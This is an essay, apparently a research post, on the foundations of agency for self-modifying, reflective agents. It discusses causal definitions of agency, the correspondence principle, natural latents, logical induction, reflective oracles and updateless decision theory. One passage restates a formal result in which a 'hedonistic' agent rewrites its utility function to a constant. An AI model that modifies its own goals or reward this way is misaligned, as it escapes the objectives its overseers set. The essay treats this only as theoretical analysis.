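A program that rewrites its own goal would produce a path like this. Orseau and colleagues give an agent a probability of $1/(t+1)$ of switching goals at step $t$, so a switch to one particular balloon out of four at step 20 has a probability of about 1/21 × 1/4 = 1/84. The program must then pursue its new goal long enough to outweigh that penalty, so it counts as an agent only if it rarely changes its goal.

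The definition also gives a clear answer for a program that makes its code faster but keeps choosing the same moves, since its goal explains its behaviour as easily as before. The answer is less clear for the chess agent that sets its utility function to a constant 1, because if it then moves at random, neither explanation works well.

But the calculation gives the same result for a program that changed its own goal, one that somebody else edited, and one built from the start to switch goals on a schedule. Everitt and colleagues proved that every self-modifying policy in their model has a counterpart that behaves identically but never modifies itself. In that model, no definition based only on outward behaviour can detect self-modification. This doesn't matter for someone studying bacteria, but a theory of reflective agents has to explain self-modification.

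### Judging an agent by how it would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead count a system as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. Tom Everitt, a co-author, had earlier led the study of the three ways to score a change of goal.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3. If the ice got worse and the mouse slid the wrong way with probability 0.75, these figures would swap, and a mouse that knew this would head left.

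A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues might classify the rock as an agent, because their method is based only on what a system actually does.

A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition either. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would behave as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a policy that has finished training is generally not an agent, but the training process is.

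The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this pattern when taken as a whole. Its search would favour different coding agents if the tests were different, so the loop of proposing, testing and selecting changes adapts to what those changes achieve. Hyperagents are harder to classify because the program contains part of the process that adapts it. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by defining an agent as any computable program, which would include a program that does nothing.

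Cai and colleagues represent this kind of self-modification by dividing an agent's tasks into user tasks and self-modification tasks. When the agent adopts a modification, the output of one task changes how it handles every later task. Kenton and colleagues' causal diagrams cannot represent this step. They separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's move and position, from mechanisms, such as its decision rule and the slipperiness of the ice. An arrow may connect two ordinary variables or two mechanisms, or run from a mechanism to the variable it governs. Representing an action that rewrites the agent's decision rule would require an arrow from an ordinary variable to a mechanism, and their algorithm for discovering these diagrams returns an error if it finds one.

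One way around this is to treat the agent's stored code as an ordinary variable and "run whatever code is stored" as the mechanism. All the arrows are then allowed, but this mechanism never adapts, so only the original choice of code counts as a decision, not the agent's later moves. Orseau and Ring reached a similar position when they let the environment run the agent and evaluated only its initial program.

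Kenton and colleagues found a related problem themselves. Suppose one agent's action affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's action affects both agents' utilities. The first agent can still benefit from having a certain decision rule if the second adapts to it, much as an agent can deter a thief by letting him read its code. Their assumptions exclude agents that benefit in this way, and their algorithm wrongly classifies the first agent's action as something other than a decision. They leave open which agents learn to influence their own utility through their decision rules.

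The causal definition therefore gives clear answers when the process that changes a policy is outside the system under study. It has trouble when an agent's own action changes the policy, or when the agent benefits from others knowing its rule. Someone who favours starting with simple agents can point out that the definition is precise enough to show where it fails. But it isn't yet known whether its theorems would still hold if the missing arrow were added.

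*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) extends this approach to systems described at more than one level. One of its theorems uses properties of a system's parts to rule out agency at a higher level. Wentworth's programme needs results like this, which go from simple parts to larger systems, but it also needs results that show when agency does emerge.

### How simple is a bacterium?

Studying simple agents first assumes that researchers can agree on what counts as one. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, doubts that agency is an inherent property that researchers can discover. His main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest route through a maze to food. If researchers block that route, it finds the next best one.

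A control theorist can model the slime mould as a network of tubes, each of which adjusts toward a target:

$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt}=\alpha(\rho_i^*-\rho_i)+\beta\sum_{j\in N(i)}(\rho_j-\rho_i)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the density of living material in tube $i$, and $\rho_i^*$ is its target density, which depends on nearby nutrients. The last term describes flow from the connected tubes $N(i)$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two effects. This model predicts that the slime mould won't learn from one trial to the next. A developmental biologist treats parts of the cell as small agents with goals and expects better responses to new challenges. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that the slime mould is an agent, because it has no representation of a goal.

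Hallgren regards these as different ways of compressing the same behaviour, each useful for certain predictions. If he is right, there may be no single theory of simple agents for a reflective theory to build on, and no fact about whether *E. coli* has a utility function beyond whether that description is useful. A self-modifying agent complicates this view because it has to choose a model of its own successor, and a poor choice could lead it to build the wrong successor.

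In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) find a self-referential loop even in bacteria. In their account, an organism compresses the details of its own chemistry into a few large-scale variables, which then constrain that chemistry. *E. coli*, for example, responds to a rise in temperature by suppressing its respiration genes, in anticipation of running out of oxygen. When warmth stops predicting a lack of oxygen, populations can evolve a weaker response.

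This loop isn't reflection in the sense that matters for self-modification. The bacterium responds to warmth as a sign of low oxygen, but it has no model of its own reasoning, and evolution revises the response over generations. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the evolving population is what adapts, much as a training process does. The example doesn't undermine Wentworth's asymmetry, but it suggests that a theory of bacteria will need to account for systems whose internal variables regulate the processes that produce them.

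### Whether the theory needs experiments

Wentworth wants to test theories of agency on existing organisms and neural networks. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends a method that relies much less on experiments. The mathematical study of agency tries to explain something in the real world but proceeds almost entirely by proving theorems, so he considers it neither quite mathematics nor quite science. The powerful agents that concern him don't exist yet, and he thinks researchers need to understand the information they have more than they need new data. He compares the field to the theory of computation, much of which was developed before modern computers.

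One commenter objected that humans and current AI models already show some agency, and that a theory covering neither is unlikely to be right about later systems. Computation may also be a rare case of an informal idea with a neat mathematical definition. Altair answered that he keeps checking his assumptions against reality and intends to apply his theory, but doesn't yet have one definite enough to test.

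Cole Wyeth, who has worked on AIXI with Hutter, predicted that language models would approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor reasonably well without extra training, which researchers can already test. He reported that the models apparently do. This is modest evidence for starting with non-reflective theories, since Solomonoff's method contains no model of the predictor itself.

The comparison with computation suggests that simple agents need not be understood first. Alan Turing's 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure logic, as commenters pointed out after Altair suggested that Turing was trying to understand computation to build better computers. Turing solved the problem by considering machines that read descriptions of machines, including their own. Self-reference was therefore part of the theory of computation from the beginning, and researchers worked out much of the theory of simpler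 machines, called finite automata, in the decades that followed.

The best evidence for Wentworth's order would be a theory that researchers developed and tested on bacteria or trained networks and then used, without changing its basic definitions, to explain when an agent should trust its successor. Adding the missing arrow to Kenton and colleagues' diagrams and showing that their theorems still hold would be a smaller success. A proof that no such extension is possible would favour starting with reflection, as would a solution to the tiling problem that worked on real systems without relying on a general theory of agency. Wentworth told Shimi he doesn't expect such a solution.

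## The correspondence principle as a demand on new theories

The correspondence principle is the demand that a new theory reproduce the results of the old one wherever the old one worked. New theories in physics have met this demand several times. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's laws, for example, although relativity and quantum mechanics now give a better account of how matter behaves. If theories of agency develop in the same way, a theory of reflective agents should agree with expected utility theory about agents that don't reflect.

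### What Bohr meant

The name comes from Niels Bohr, who used it for something narrower. In Bohr's early model of the atom, an electron could occupy only certain orbits, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the atom gave off light when the electron jumped from one orbit to another. In classical physics, the orbiting itself would produce the light, at the frequencies of the electron's motion. These are a basic frequency and whole-number multiples of it, called harmonics.

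Bohr found several links between the jumps and the harmonics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle* describes one reading, on which an electron can jump by a given number of orbits only if its classical motion contains the harmonic with that number. If the motion contains only the first and third harmonics, an electron in orbit 100 can jump to orbit 99 or 97 but not to orbit 98. This rule applies to small and large orbits, but the frequencies of the light and the harmonics agree only for large ones. In hydrogen, a jump from orbit 100 to orbit 99 gives off light with a frequency about 1.5 per cent above the electron's classical frequency in orbit 100. For a jump from orbit 2 to orbit 1, the light has three times the classical frequency in orbit 2.

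Scholars disagree about which of these links Bohr had in mind, but they agree that he didn't mean a general requirement to recover classical mechanics. When his collaborator Léon Rosenfeld suggested something similar, Bohr protested that it was just "an obvious requirement for the theory", not a principle. By 1933 Max Born was presenting that requirement as Bohr's principle, and most physicists now use the name in Born's sense.

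### A limit that works

Relativity shows what meeting the requirement looks like. An object of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has the kinetic energy

$$K=mc^2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}-1\right)=\tfrac12mv^2\left(1+\tfrac34\frac{v^2}{c^2}+\tfrac58\frac{v^4}{c^4}+\dots\right)$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Newton's formula, $\tfrac12mv^2$, is the first term. The table gives both energies as multiples of $mc^2$.

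| Speed | Newton | Relativity | Relativity is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of $c$ | 0.00005 | 0.000050004 | 0.0075% |
| 10% of $c$ | 0.005 | 0.00504 | 0.76% |
| 50% of $c$ | 0.125 | 0.155 | 24% |
| 90% of $c$ | 0.405 | 1.294 | 220% |

A car at 30 metres per second moves at a ten-millionth of the speed of light, so Newton's formula understates its kinetic energy by less than one part in 100 trillion. Relativity therefore explains why Newton's formula passed every test with slow objects, and gives the size of the error for fast ones.

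Some textbooks derive Newton's formula by letting $c$ go to infinity instead. The philosopher Larry Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, finds this suspicious because relativity requires $c$ to be constant. Letting $v$ shrink, as in the table, avoids the problem.

### Post's principle and the changed meaning of "mass"

In 1971 the philosopher Heinz Post generalised the requirement to all of science. Roughly, an acceptable new theory should account for its predecessor's success by "degenerating" into that predecessor under the conditions where tests had confirmed it well. Post meant this both as a description of history and as a guide for scientists looking for new theories. He found only one counterexample, the relation between quantum and classical mechanics, and he counted it as a shortcoming of quantum mechanics, which makes the principle hard to test. According to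 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hans Radder later argued that the principle does hold in this case.

The historian Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), had already denied that anyone can derive Newton's laws from Einstein's. Einsteinian mass can turn into energy, which Newtonian mass cannot do. The first term of the series looks like Newton's formula, but its $m$ still stands for Einsteinian mass. Kuhn accepts that the derivation explains why Newton's laws seemed to work, and that it justifies drivers in acting as though they lived in a Newtonian universe, but he rejects the claim that the old theory survives as a special case.

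Kuhn rejects the defence that only the tested part of Newton's theory ever deserved belief, and that this part survives intact. He argues that the same defence would save any theory that ever worked. It would also stop research, because scientists could never rely on a theory in an area where nobody had tried it.

Kuhn also describes explanations that were lost when a new theory replaced an old one. Chemists once held that metals consist of different earths combined with a single substance, phlogiston, which explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Lavoisier's chemistry dropped phlogiston and could not explain the resemblance, but for much of the nineteenth century chemists didn't consider this a flaw. Quantum mechanics eventually let them explain such qualities again. A better theory can therefore leave an old question unanswered for more than a century.

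Paul Feyerabend went further in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), arguing that a new general theory changes the meaning even of some words scientists use to report observations. One of his best-known examples is temperature. Its definition in classical thermodynamics depends on a law without exceptions, but the corresponding law in statistical mechanics is only probabilistic, so nothing in the newer theory means exactly what "temperature" used to mean.

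The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives Kenneth Schaffner's reply. The new theory has to imply a corrected version of the old theory, rather than the old theory itself. The corrected version has to predict more accurately than the old theory while closely resembling it, and the new theory has to explain why the old one did as well as it did. Galileo held that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. By Newton's law, gravity is about 0.03 per cent weaker a kilometre up, so Galileo's law contradicts Newton's and can't be deduced from it. But Newton's law explains why Galileo's measurements came out as they did. Schaffner's account leaves "closely resembling" vague, though in cases like kinetic energy the series makes it precise.

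### Lost objects and surviving mathematics

Laudan's main objection is that a new theory may drop things the old one took to exist. He argues that an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if the new one gives a value to every quantity in the old one. Nineteenth-century physicists explained light as waves in an aether, which had a density and an internal structure. Relativity has no aether, so it gives no value for the aether's density, even at low speeds. Laudan lists a dozen other successful theories built around things that turned out not to exist, such as the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy and caloric, the supposed fluid of heat. He adds that scientists who insisted that new theories keep old ones as limiting cases would have had to reject both relativity and statistical mechanics.

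Saunders (1993), in *To What Physics Corresponds*, defends Post for mathematical physics only. He thinks many of the losses were interpretations of a theory rather than working parts of it. For example, nobody had found a satisfactory mechanical model of the aether, so physicists lost no successful model when they gave up the aether. Mathematical structure has lasted much better. Ancient astronomers described planets as moving on circles whose centres moved on other circles. In modern notation, each circle is one term in a sum of steady rotations, and physicists still use such sums in Fourier analysis.

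This is a good defence, but it covers only theories with what Saunders calls a "well-confirmed body of quantitative applications". Expected utility theory is mathematical, but as advice about how to choose, it has no comparable record of measurements.

### When the limit is not smooth

Even when both theories are mathematical, the old one may not be the limit of the new one. The encyclopedia illustrates this with two quadratic equations containing a small number $\varepsilon$. The first is $x^2+x-9\varepsilon=0$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, its solutions are about 0.009 and −1.009. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, they approach 0 and −1, which are also the solutions when $\varepsilon$ is exactly 0.

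The second equation is $\varepsilon x^2+x-9=0$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, its solutions are about 8.9 and −1,009. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, one solution approaches 9 and the other goes to minus infinity. When $\varepsilon$ is 0, there is only one solution. Mathematicians call a limit like this singular.

Singular limits are common in physics. In the ray theory of light, intensity is infinite along the lines and surfaces where rays focus, including those that produce rainbows. In the wave theory the intensity there is finite, however short the wavelength, so the ray theory is not a smooth limit of the wave theory.

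The agent that wants somebody to press a button behaves similarly. Suppose it fully trusts its later self and has a deadline of $N$ days. For any $N$, it waits until the last day, when it can't leave the job to anyone else, and then presses. As $N$ grows, the press moves further away, like the runaway solution, and an agent with no deadline never presses. We may therefore learn nothing about agents without a deadline from results about agents with long ones.

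Andrew Wayne (2012), in *Emergence and singular limits*, uses a standard equation for a self-sustaining oscillation to show that a complete explanation in terms of the underlying laws can exist even when the limit is singular. He disagrees with philosophers who infer from singular limits that the newer theory can't fully explain what the older one described. When the limit is singular, one can't recover the old theory simply by setting a parameter to zero, but the new theory may still account for the old one's success in some other way.

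### Why scientists should obey the principle

Post's principle needs a justification if it is to guide anyone. Shaffer (2008), in *Re-formulating The Generalized Correspondence Principle*, examines two justifications and rejects both. One treats the principle as a convention that partly defines science. But a convention gives no reason to believe that following it leads to better theories, and scientists have often broken this one.

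The other justification is that well-confirmed information is valuable, so scientists shouldn't discard it. Shaffer replies that when concepts change, only bare equations and constants carry over. An equation whose symbols have no interpretation makes no claim about the world, so evidence can't confirm it.

Shaffer's argument is strong against the idea that new theories should keep as much of the old ones as possible, but weaker against Bohr's "obvious requirement". Whatever Newton's $m$ meant, people measured where the planets were and how long objects took to fall. A new theory that gets those measurements wrong is worse because it doesn't fit the evidence, and we don't need any special respect for older theories to say so.

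### Turning the demand into a theorem

Wentworth wants to know when a new theory must also preserve some of the old theory's structure. He starts from the informal version of the principle, Egan's Law, named after the novelist Greg Egan: "it all adds up to normality". In 2020 he asked for an Egan's Theorem. Suppose someone finds a pattern in some data that is very unlikely to be a coincidence, or that makes the data much easier to compress. The theorem would identify a structure that every sufficiently good model of the data must contain. Any such model must predict the pattern, but Wentworth hoped to show that it must also contain something corresponding to the old model's concepts, such as temperature or a flower.

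In October 2020 he proved a theorem of this kind for two observed quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$, whose joint probabilities the researchers know exactly. A theory can be any program that generates the two quantities from independent random inputs. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related, the program must contain some variable $U$ that accounts for the relation, so that they are independent once $U$ is fixed. Wentworth asked when there is some information $U^*$ that one can work out from every possible $U$ and that also accounts for the relation by itself. The answer is that $U^*$ exists exactly when the quantities vary independently apart from a deterministic constraint:

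$$f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)\text{ always, and }X_1,X_2\text{ are independent given this shared value}$$

The shared value is then $U^*$.

Suppose two displays each show a colour and a digit. The colours always match, and the digits are random. If a theory allowed a value of $U$ that left open whether the colour was red or blue, the displays would be independent given that value, so sometimes one would show red and the other blue. This never happens, so $U$ must determine the colour. A new theory of the displays might contain only voltages, but anyone could still work out the colour from them.

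Now suppose the colours match only 90 per cent of the time. In one theory, the second display copies the first with occasional errors. In another, the first copies the second. To be present in both theories, $U^*$ would have to depend on the first display in one and on the second in the other, yet be the same in both. Because the displays sometimes disagree, in both directions, $U^*$ could not depend on the colours at all. The two theories are therefore not guaranteed to have any common structure.

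Wentworth acknowledges that most probability distributions fail his condition, but he thinks science has many cases that nearly meet it. Two large samples of the same gas give almost exactly the same temperature, even though one molecule is little guide to it. Two sets of measurements likewise give almost the same gravitational constant, so some counterpart of that constant should appear in any later theory. This step assumes that the theorem still holds when the condition is only approximately met, which he had not proved. He also hoped to drop the assumption that researchers know the true distribution.

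### The maximum entropy version

A month later Wentworth published a simpler theorem about maximum entropy models, which match certain known averages and otherwise assume as little as possible. Suppose it rains on 60 per cent of days and is windy on 20 per cent. An old model includes only the figure for rain and a new one only the figure for wind, and each gives the other kind of weather a probability of 50 per cent. Recording the weather with the most efficient code based on the old model takes an average of 1.97 bits a day. The new model is better and needs only 1.72. But its probability for rain is wrong, and a third model that includes both figures needs 1.69 bits.

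The theorem generalises this result. A maximum entropy model is the best predictor in a certain family, and adding another average enlarges the family, so the combined model can't predict worse than the new one. If the two predict equally well and the best model is unique, they are the same model. The new model therefore either gets the old model's averages right already or can be improved by adding them.

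Wentworth calls this result close to trivial. It assumes that both averages are known with certainty, and it reveals little about a model's internal structure. He also warns that two models can make the same predictions now and diverge later. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Adding this average to a model that has no information about the weather changes none of its predictions. But if we then add to both versions the fact that 40 per cent of days are both rainy and windy, the version without the rain average raises the probability of rain to 60 per cent, while the other keeps it at 50.

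### What natural latents add

Wentworth's later work with David Lorell on natural latents removes one gap in the October theorem by allowing for error. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly in a model. In the simplest version, a latent is natural if two observed quantities are nearly independent once it is fixed and either quantity alone nearly determines it.

For example, each of two batches of 10,000 coin tosses reveals the coin's bias to within about 0.01, and once the bias is known, one batch gives no information about the other. Any other model that explains the similarity between the batches must contain nearly the same information. The uncertainty it leaves about the natural latent (here, the bias), in bits, is at most the sum of the errors in the conditions. If the quantities still share 0.01 bits of information given the other model's latent, and each leaves 0.02 bits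 of uncertainty about the natural latent, then the other model leaves at most 0.05 bits.

In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell also proved that, without further assumptions, these are the most general conditions under which one agent can be sure of translating its latents into another's. They still assume that both agents make the same predictions about what they observe.

An agent's goal could be a natural latent. Suppose an observer can work out the goal from either of two long stretches of behaviour that are unrelated apart from the goal. Any later theory that predicts the behaviour equally well must then contain the information we now call the goal, perhaps under another name. But if the agent rewrites its goal between the two stretches, neither stretch alone reveals both goals, and the theorem no longer guarantees that a later theory will keep this information. The theorem therefore most strongly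 supports keeping the concept of a goal for agents that don't modify themselves.

### Predictions, theorems and advice

All these results are about predictive theories. Economists use expected utility theory to predict what people will do, but it is also a standard for how to choose. Whether a theory of reflective agents has to reproduce it depends on whether it is being treated as a predictive theory or as a standard.

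A new theory of agency should recover the successful predictions of expected utility theory for the same reason that new theories in physics should recover Newton's. If assuming a goal predicts a triangle's path to a balloon better than any fixed rule does, a wider theory that also covers such triangles should predict the path at least as well. But expected utility theory has been less consistently accurate than Newton's. Many people choose one way before a lottery draw and the other way after it, and a new theory need not repeat the old one's mistake about them. Expected utility theory can also fit almost any behaviour if the theorist is free to choose the utilities afterwards, so the successes worth recovering are predictions that used utilities already fixed by earlier choices.

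Theorems are different because no new theory can refute them. Hammond's result about agents that can always carry out their plans will remain true of any agent that satisfies its assumptions. The open question is whether a theory of reflective agents should include such agents as a special case. If it does, researchers can keep using decades of results about learning and games without proving them again. But no possible machine satisfies some of the old assumptions. For example, no computer knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it might be better for a theory of real agents to prove similar conclusions from weaker assumptions than to include the ideal case.

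The correspondence principle is hardest to apply to practical advice. A commenter asked Wentworth whether adding up to normality means that a new theory must leave practical recommendations unchanged, and pointed out that relativity changed how engineers design satellites. Wentworth answered that if people have tried two policies and one worked better by some measure, any better theory must reproduce that result. If a new theory leads to different recommendations, he said, the old theory should have made poor predictions somewhere. He set moral questions aside.

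That answer covers facts about what works. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists accept that people who take one box end up richer on average, but still recommend taking both. Running the experiment again wouldn't settle their disagreement with evidential decision theorists, because both sides expect the same results.

We still have a reason to ask a new theory to agree with some of the old advice, because judgements about easy cases are the nearest thing to data that a theory of rational choice has. If a new theory implied that the walker should leave the umbrella at home, most people would take this as evidence against it. But such judgements may themselves come from the old theory, in which case citing them in support of the old theory is circular. Kuhn observed that rival scientific schools argue in this way when each judges the other by its own standards. A new theory also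 can't agree with all of the old advice, since the causal and evidential theories disagree about Newcomb's problem.

The demand would still be too strict if it covered only advice on which the older theories agree. Both advise against paying in counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed heads, so the demand would rule out updateless decision theory without considering the arguments for it. A more reasonable demand is that a new theory should change the agreed advice only when its defenders can identify something in the problem that the older theories left out. Defenders of updateless decision theory can do this, because what Omega pays on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads, and nothing similar is true of the umbrella. They can compare this feature to speeds near that of light, where Newton's formula is also inaccurate. But experiments showed that Newton's predictions fail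 at those speeds, whereas an agent that has seen heads and cares only about what can still happen can deny that keeping its 10 dollars was a failure.

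## What reflective theories give back when reflection is removed

A theory of reflective agents can meet the demand for correspondence most simply by reducing to an ordinary theory when the agent stops reflecting. Whether it does depends on what is removed. Taking away the actions that change the agent, giving it unlimited time to think, and stopping its choices from influencing anything outside its own situation each restore a different part of the ordinary theory.

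### Taking away the modifying actions

Everitt and colleagues remark that their model reduces to that of a standard agent if the agent can install only one policy. They don't give a proof, but there is a short one. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that an action installs, and let $\pi$ be a policy that always reinstalls itself.

1. The realistic value of an action is $\mathbb{E}[u(hae)+\gamma V_{\text{realistic}}^{\pi'}(hae)]$.
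2. The installed policy is always $\pi$, so this becomes $\mathbb{E}[u(hae)+\gamma V_{\text{realistic}}^{\pi}(hae)]$.
3. The standard value function satisfies the same equation.
4. The equation has only one bounded solution. If two solutions differed by at most $d$, the equation would imply that they differ by at most $\gamma d$, then $\gamma^2 d$ and so on, so they don't differ at all.

The realistic formula therefore reduces exactly to the ordinary theory. However, the same argument works for the ignorant and hedonistic formulas, because an agent that never changes its utility function scores the future with the same $u$ throughout. All three formulas give careful chess forever a value of 6. They differ only on the swap to a constant utility function, which the hedonistic agent makes and the realistic agent refuses. Two formulas that can ruin an agent also reduce to the ordinary theory,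 so doing so is weak evidence for a theory of self-modification.

### Unlimited time to think

For logical induction, the ordinary theory appears as deliberation time grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove first that the price of every sentence settles down to a limit. If the price of some sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share whenever it was cheap and sell it whenever it was expensive. The trader would gain at least 20 cents each time and never have more than 40 cents at risk, so its gains would have no upper limit. No efficient trader can do this to a logical inductor. (The full proof makes the trader switch gradually between buying and selling, as the rules of the market require.)

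They then prove that the limiting prices are coherent. By a result of Gaifman's, it is enough to show that theorems get probability 1, refutable sentences get 0, and the probabilities of two mutually exclusive sentences add up to the probability that one of them is true. Suppose two such sentences had limiting prices of 30 and 40 cents, while "one or the other" cost 60 cents. A trader could sell a share of each for 70 cents and buy a share of the combined sentence for 60. The payouts cancel whatever turns out to be true, so the trader keeps 10 cents and can do the same the next day.

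In the limit, then, the reasoner has the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian who knows every logical consequence of the axioms, but it doesn't have them on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could be 100 per cent sure both that a certain program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1, until it finished running the program, and still be coherent in the limit. Demski and colleagues describe logical inductors whose prices obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day. These could still make this mistake, because the two claims contradict each other only given some facts about numbers.

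Logical inductors learn to respect relationships between claims long before they can settle the individual claims, and this is the theory's main achievement. Coherence in the limit is easier to achieve, and an algorithm that Demski published in 2012 already had it.

The comparison with relativity fails here. There is no computable bound on how long a logical inductor takes to become accurate, so a designer can't use the theorem to determine when it is safe to treat the inductor as an ordinary Bayesian.

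### Worlds that never consult the oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an agent with a reflective oracle always takes an action with the highest expected utility by the causal standard. In their simplest example, the agent receives $20 if it outputs 0 and $15 if it outputs 1. The example has no other agents, so only this agent consults the oracle.

If $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 0.75, the agent's comparison program outputs 1 with probability

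$$\tfrac12(1+0.75-1)=0.375$$

Anyone can work this out without an oracle. Since 0.375 is below one half, a reflective oracle has to answer 0, and the agent gets $20. The same reasoning applies in general. If the world's program never consults the oracle, the expected utility of each action is an ordinary number, and the agent uses the oracle only to learn which number is larger. When two actions are tied, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is acceptable under expected utility theory.

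This result holds whichever reflective oracle the agent has, although programs that do consult the oracle can behave very differently depending on which one it is. Wyeth and colleagues note that for any probability measure, however hard to compute, some reflective oracle would let a program compute it.

An agent's choice need not change when it occasionally faces another reflective agent. In a variant of matching pennies, the first player usually faces a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but with probability $q$ it faces another agent that uses the oracle. Even if that agent always shows tails, showing heads wins with probability $0.6(1-q)$, which is more than one half when $q$ is below one sixth. For any such $q$, the first player always shows heads, as it would against the coin alone.

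If the coin is fair, the first player has no such margin, and both players have to show heads half the time for every $q$ above zero. When $q$ is zero, the first player may do anything. The ordinary theory still permits what the reflective agent does, but it doesn't explain why the agent does it.

### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

Planning in advance and updating on evidence usually lead to the same result. Greaves and Wallace (2006) prove a version of this for beliefs in *Justifying conditionalization*. Under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximises the expected value of one's future beliefs, when one values them for features such as accuracy.

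For example, rain follows the walker's rainy forecast 90 per cent of the time. Before hearing the forecast, the walker chooses a credence $x$ in rain to adopt if the forecast is rainy. The penalty is the squared difference between $x$ and the truth (1 for rain, 0 for dry). Given a rainy forecast, the expected penalty is $0.9(1-x)^2+0.1x^2$, which is lowest when $x$ is 0.9, the credence that conditionalization recommends. An agent that could rewrite its updating rule and cared only about this penalty would therefore choose conditionalization.

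A similar argument shows when UDT recovers ordinary updating for actions. Let $\varphi_a$ be the statement "I do $a$ when I observe $o$". By the ordinary rules of probability, the value that UDT 1.0 gives to $a$ is a sum over everything the agent might have observed:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[u\mid\varphi_a]=\sum_{o'}p(o'\mid\varphi_a)\;\mathbb{E}_p[u\mid\varphi_a,o']$$

Each possible observation $o'$ is a branch.

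1. Suppose the choice of $a$ doesn't affect the probability of any branch. Then $p(o'\mid\varphi_a)$ is just $p(o')$.
2. Suppose it doesn't affect the value of any branch except $o$ either. Then all the other terms add up to a constant $C$.
3. The value of $a$ is therefore $p(o)\,\mathbb{E}_p[u\mid\varphi_a,o]+C$.
4. Since $p(o)$ and $C$ are the same for every action, the best action is the one with the highest $\mathbb{E}_p[u\mid\varphi_a,o]$, which is its expected utility after updating on $o$.

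Demski and colleagues state this condition without presenting it as a theorem, and they credit Dai with a similar observation from 2009. The agent in line 4 is an updating evidential agent. It also agrees with a causal agent if its choice carries no evidence about states it can't influence.

In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil gives a version for whole games. A player who never forgets anything can update as usual and work backwards from the end, as long as the player's strategy affects the game only through the moves the player actually makes. A predictor like Omega violates this condition because it responds to what the player would do in a situation that may never arise.

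Demski and colleagues require only that the effect on other branches be negligible, but what counts as negligible depends on the probability of the agent's own branch. Suppose the choice makes a difference of at most $\eta$ dollars when averaged over the other branches, weighted by prior probability. The agent's own branch has weight $p(o)$ in line 3, so the agent may give up as much as $\eta/p(o)$ dollars in that branch. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, the sequence the agent has seen had a prior probability of about one in a million. An average difference of one cent in the other branches could then outweigh more than 10,000 dollars in the agent's own branch. The outside effects therefore have to be closer to zero when the agent's observations are more detailed.

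### The biased coin

Demski and colleagues illustrate the condition with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega picks a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value and tosses it a few times for the agent to see. Omega then tosses it once more for the same stakes as before, 10 dollars on heads and 100 on tails.

Suppose first that Omega asks what the agent would have done after the same demonstration tosses. If these give the final toss a probability $p$ of landing heads, a policy of paying after this demonstration is worth

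$$-10p+100(1-p)=100-110p$$

This is positive when $p$ is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of another head after $k$ heads in a row is $(k+1)/(k+2)$. After eight heads, this is 9/10 and the policy is worth 1 dollar, so the agent pays. After nine, it is 10/11 and the agent is indifferent. After ten, it is 11/12 and the policy is worth about −83 cents, so the agent refuses.

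The agent has updated on the demonstration, because its choice after one sequence of tosses does not affect what it gets after another. But it has not updated on the final toss, because its choice on heads determines what it gets on tails. An ordinary updating agent would refuse after every sequence.

Now suppose Omega pays on tails with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, counting every demonstration the agent might have seen. Paying after ten heads now also earns money in branches where the demonstration went differently. For each unit of prior probability of seeing ten heads, paying earns $\tfrac12\times100=50$ dollars, because the average coin is fair, and costs $10p$, which is at most 10 dollars. The agent therefore pays whatever the demonstration shows. It has the same evidence as before, but the condition for updating on that evidence no longer holds.

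### Newcomb's problem without self-modification

In Newcomb's problem, UDT and causal decision theory disagree even if the agent cannot modify itself. The agent sees the same two boxes whatever the predictor did, so it has nothing to update on, and UDT's formula is the same as the evidential one. UDT therefore takes one box, while a causal agent takes both. Neither calculation involves self-modifying actions, so forbidding them changes neither choice.

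The causal advice does return if the predictor becomes less accurate. If the predictor is right with probability $q$, taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ dollars and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000(1-q)+1{,}000$. Below an accuracy of 50.05 per cent, both theories recommend taking both boxes. Recovering causal decision theory here requires weakening the link between the agent's choice and the prediction.

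AlephNeil mentions that evaluating the choice separately for each prediction also gives the same result. Whether or not self-modification is possible, causal theorists think this is the right way to evaluate the choice, and defenders of UDT disagree.

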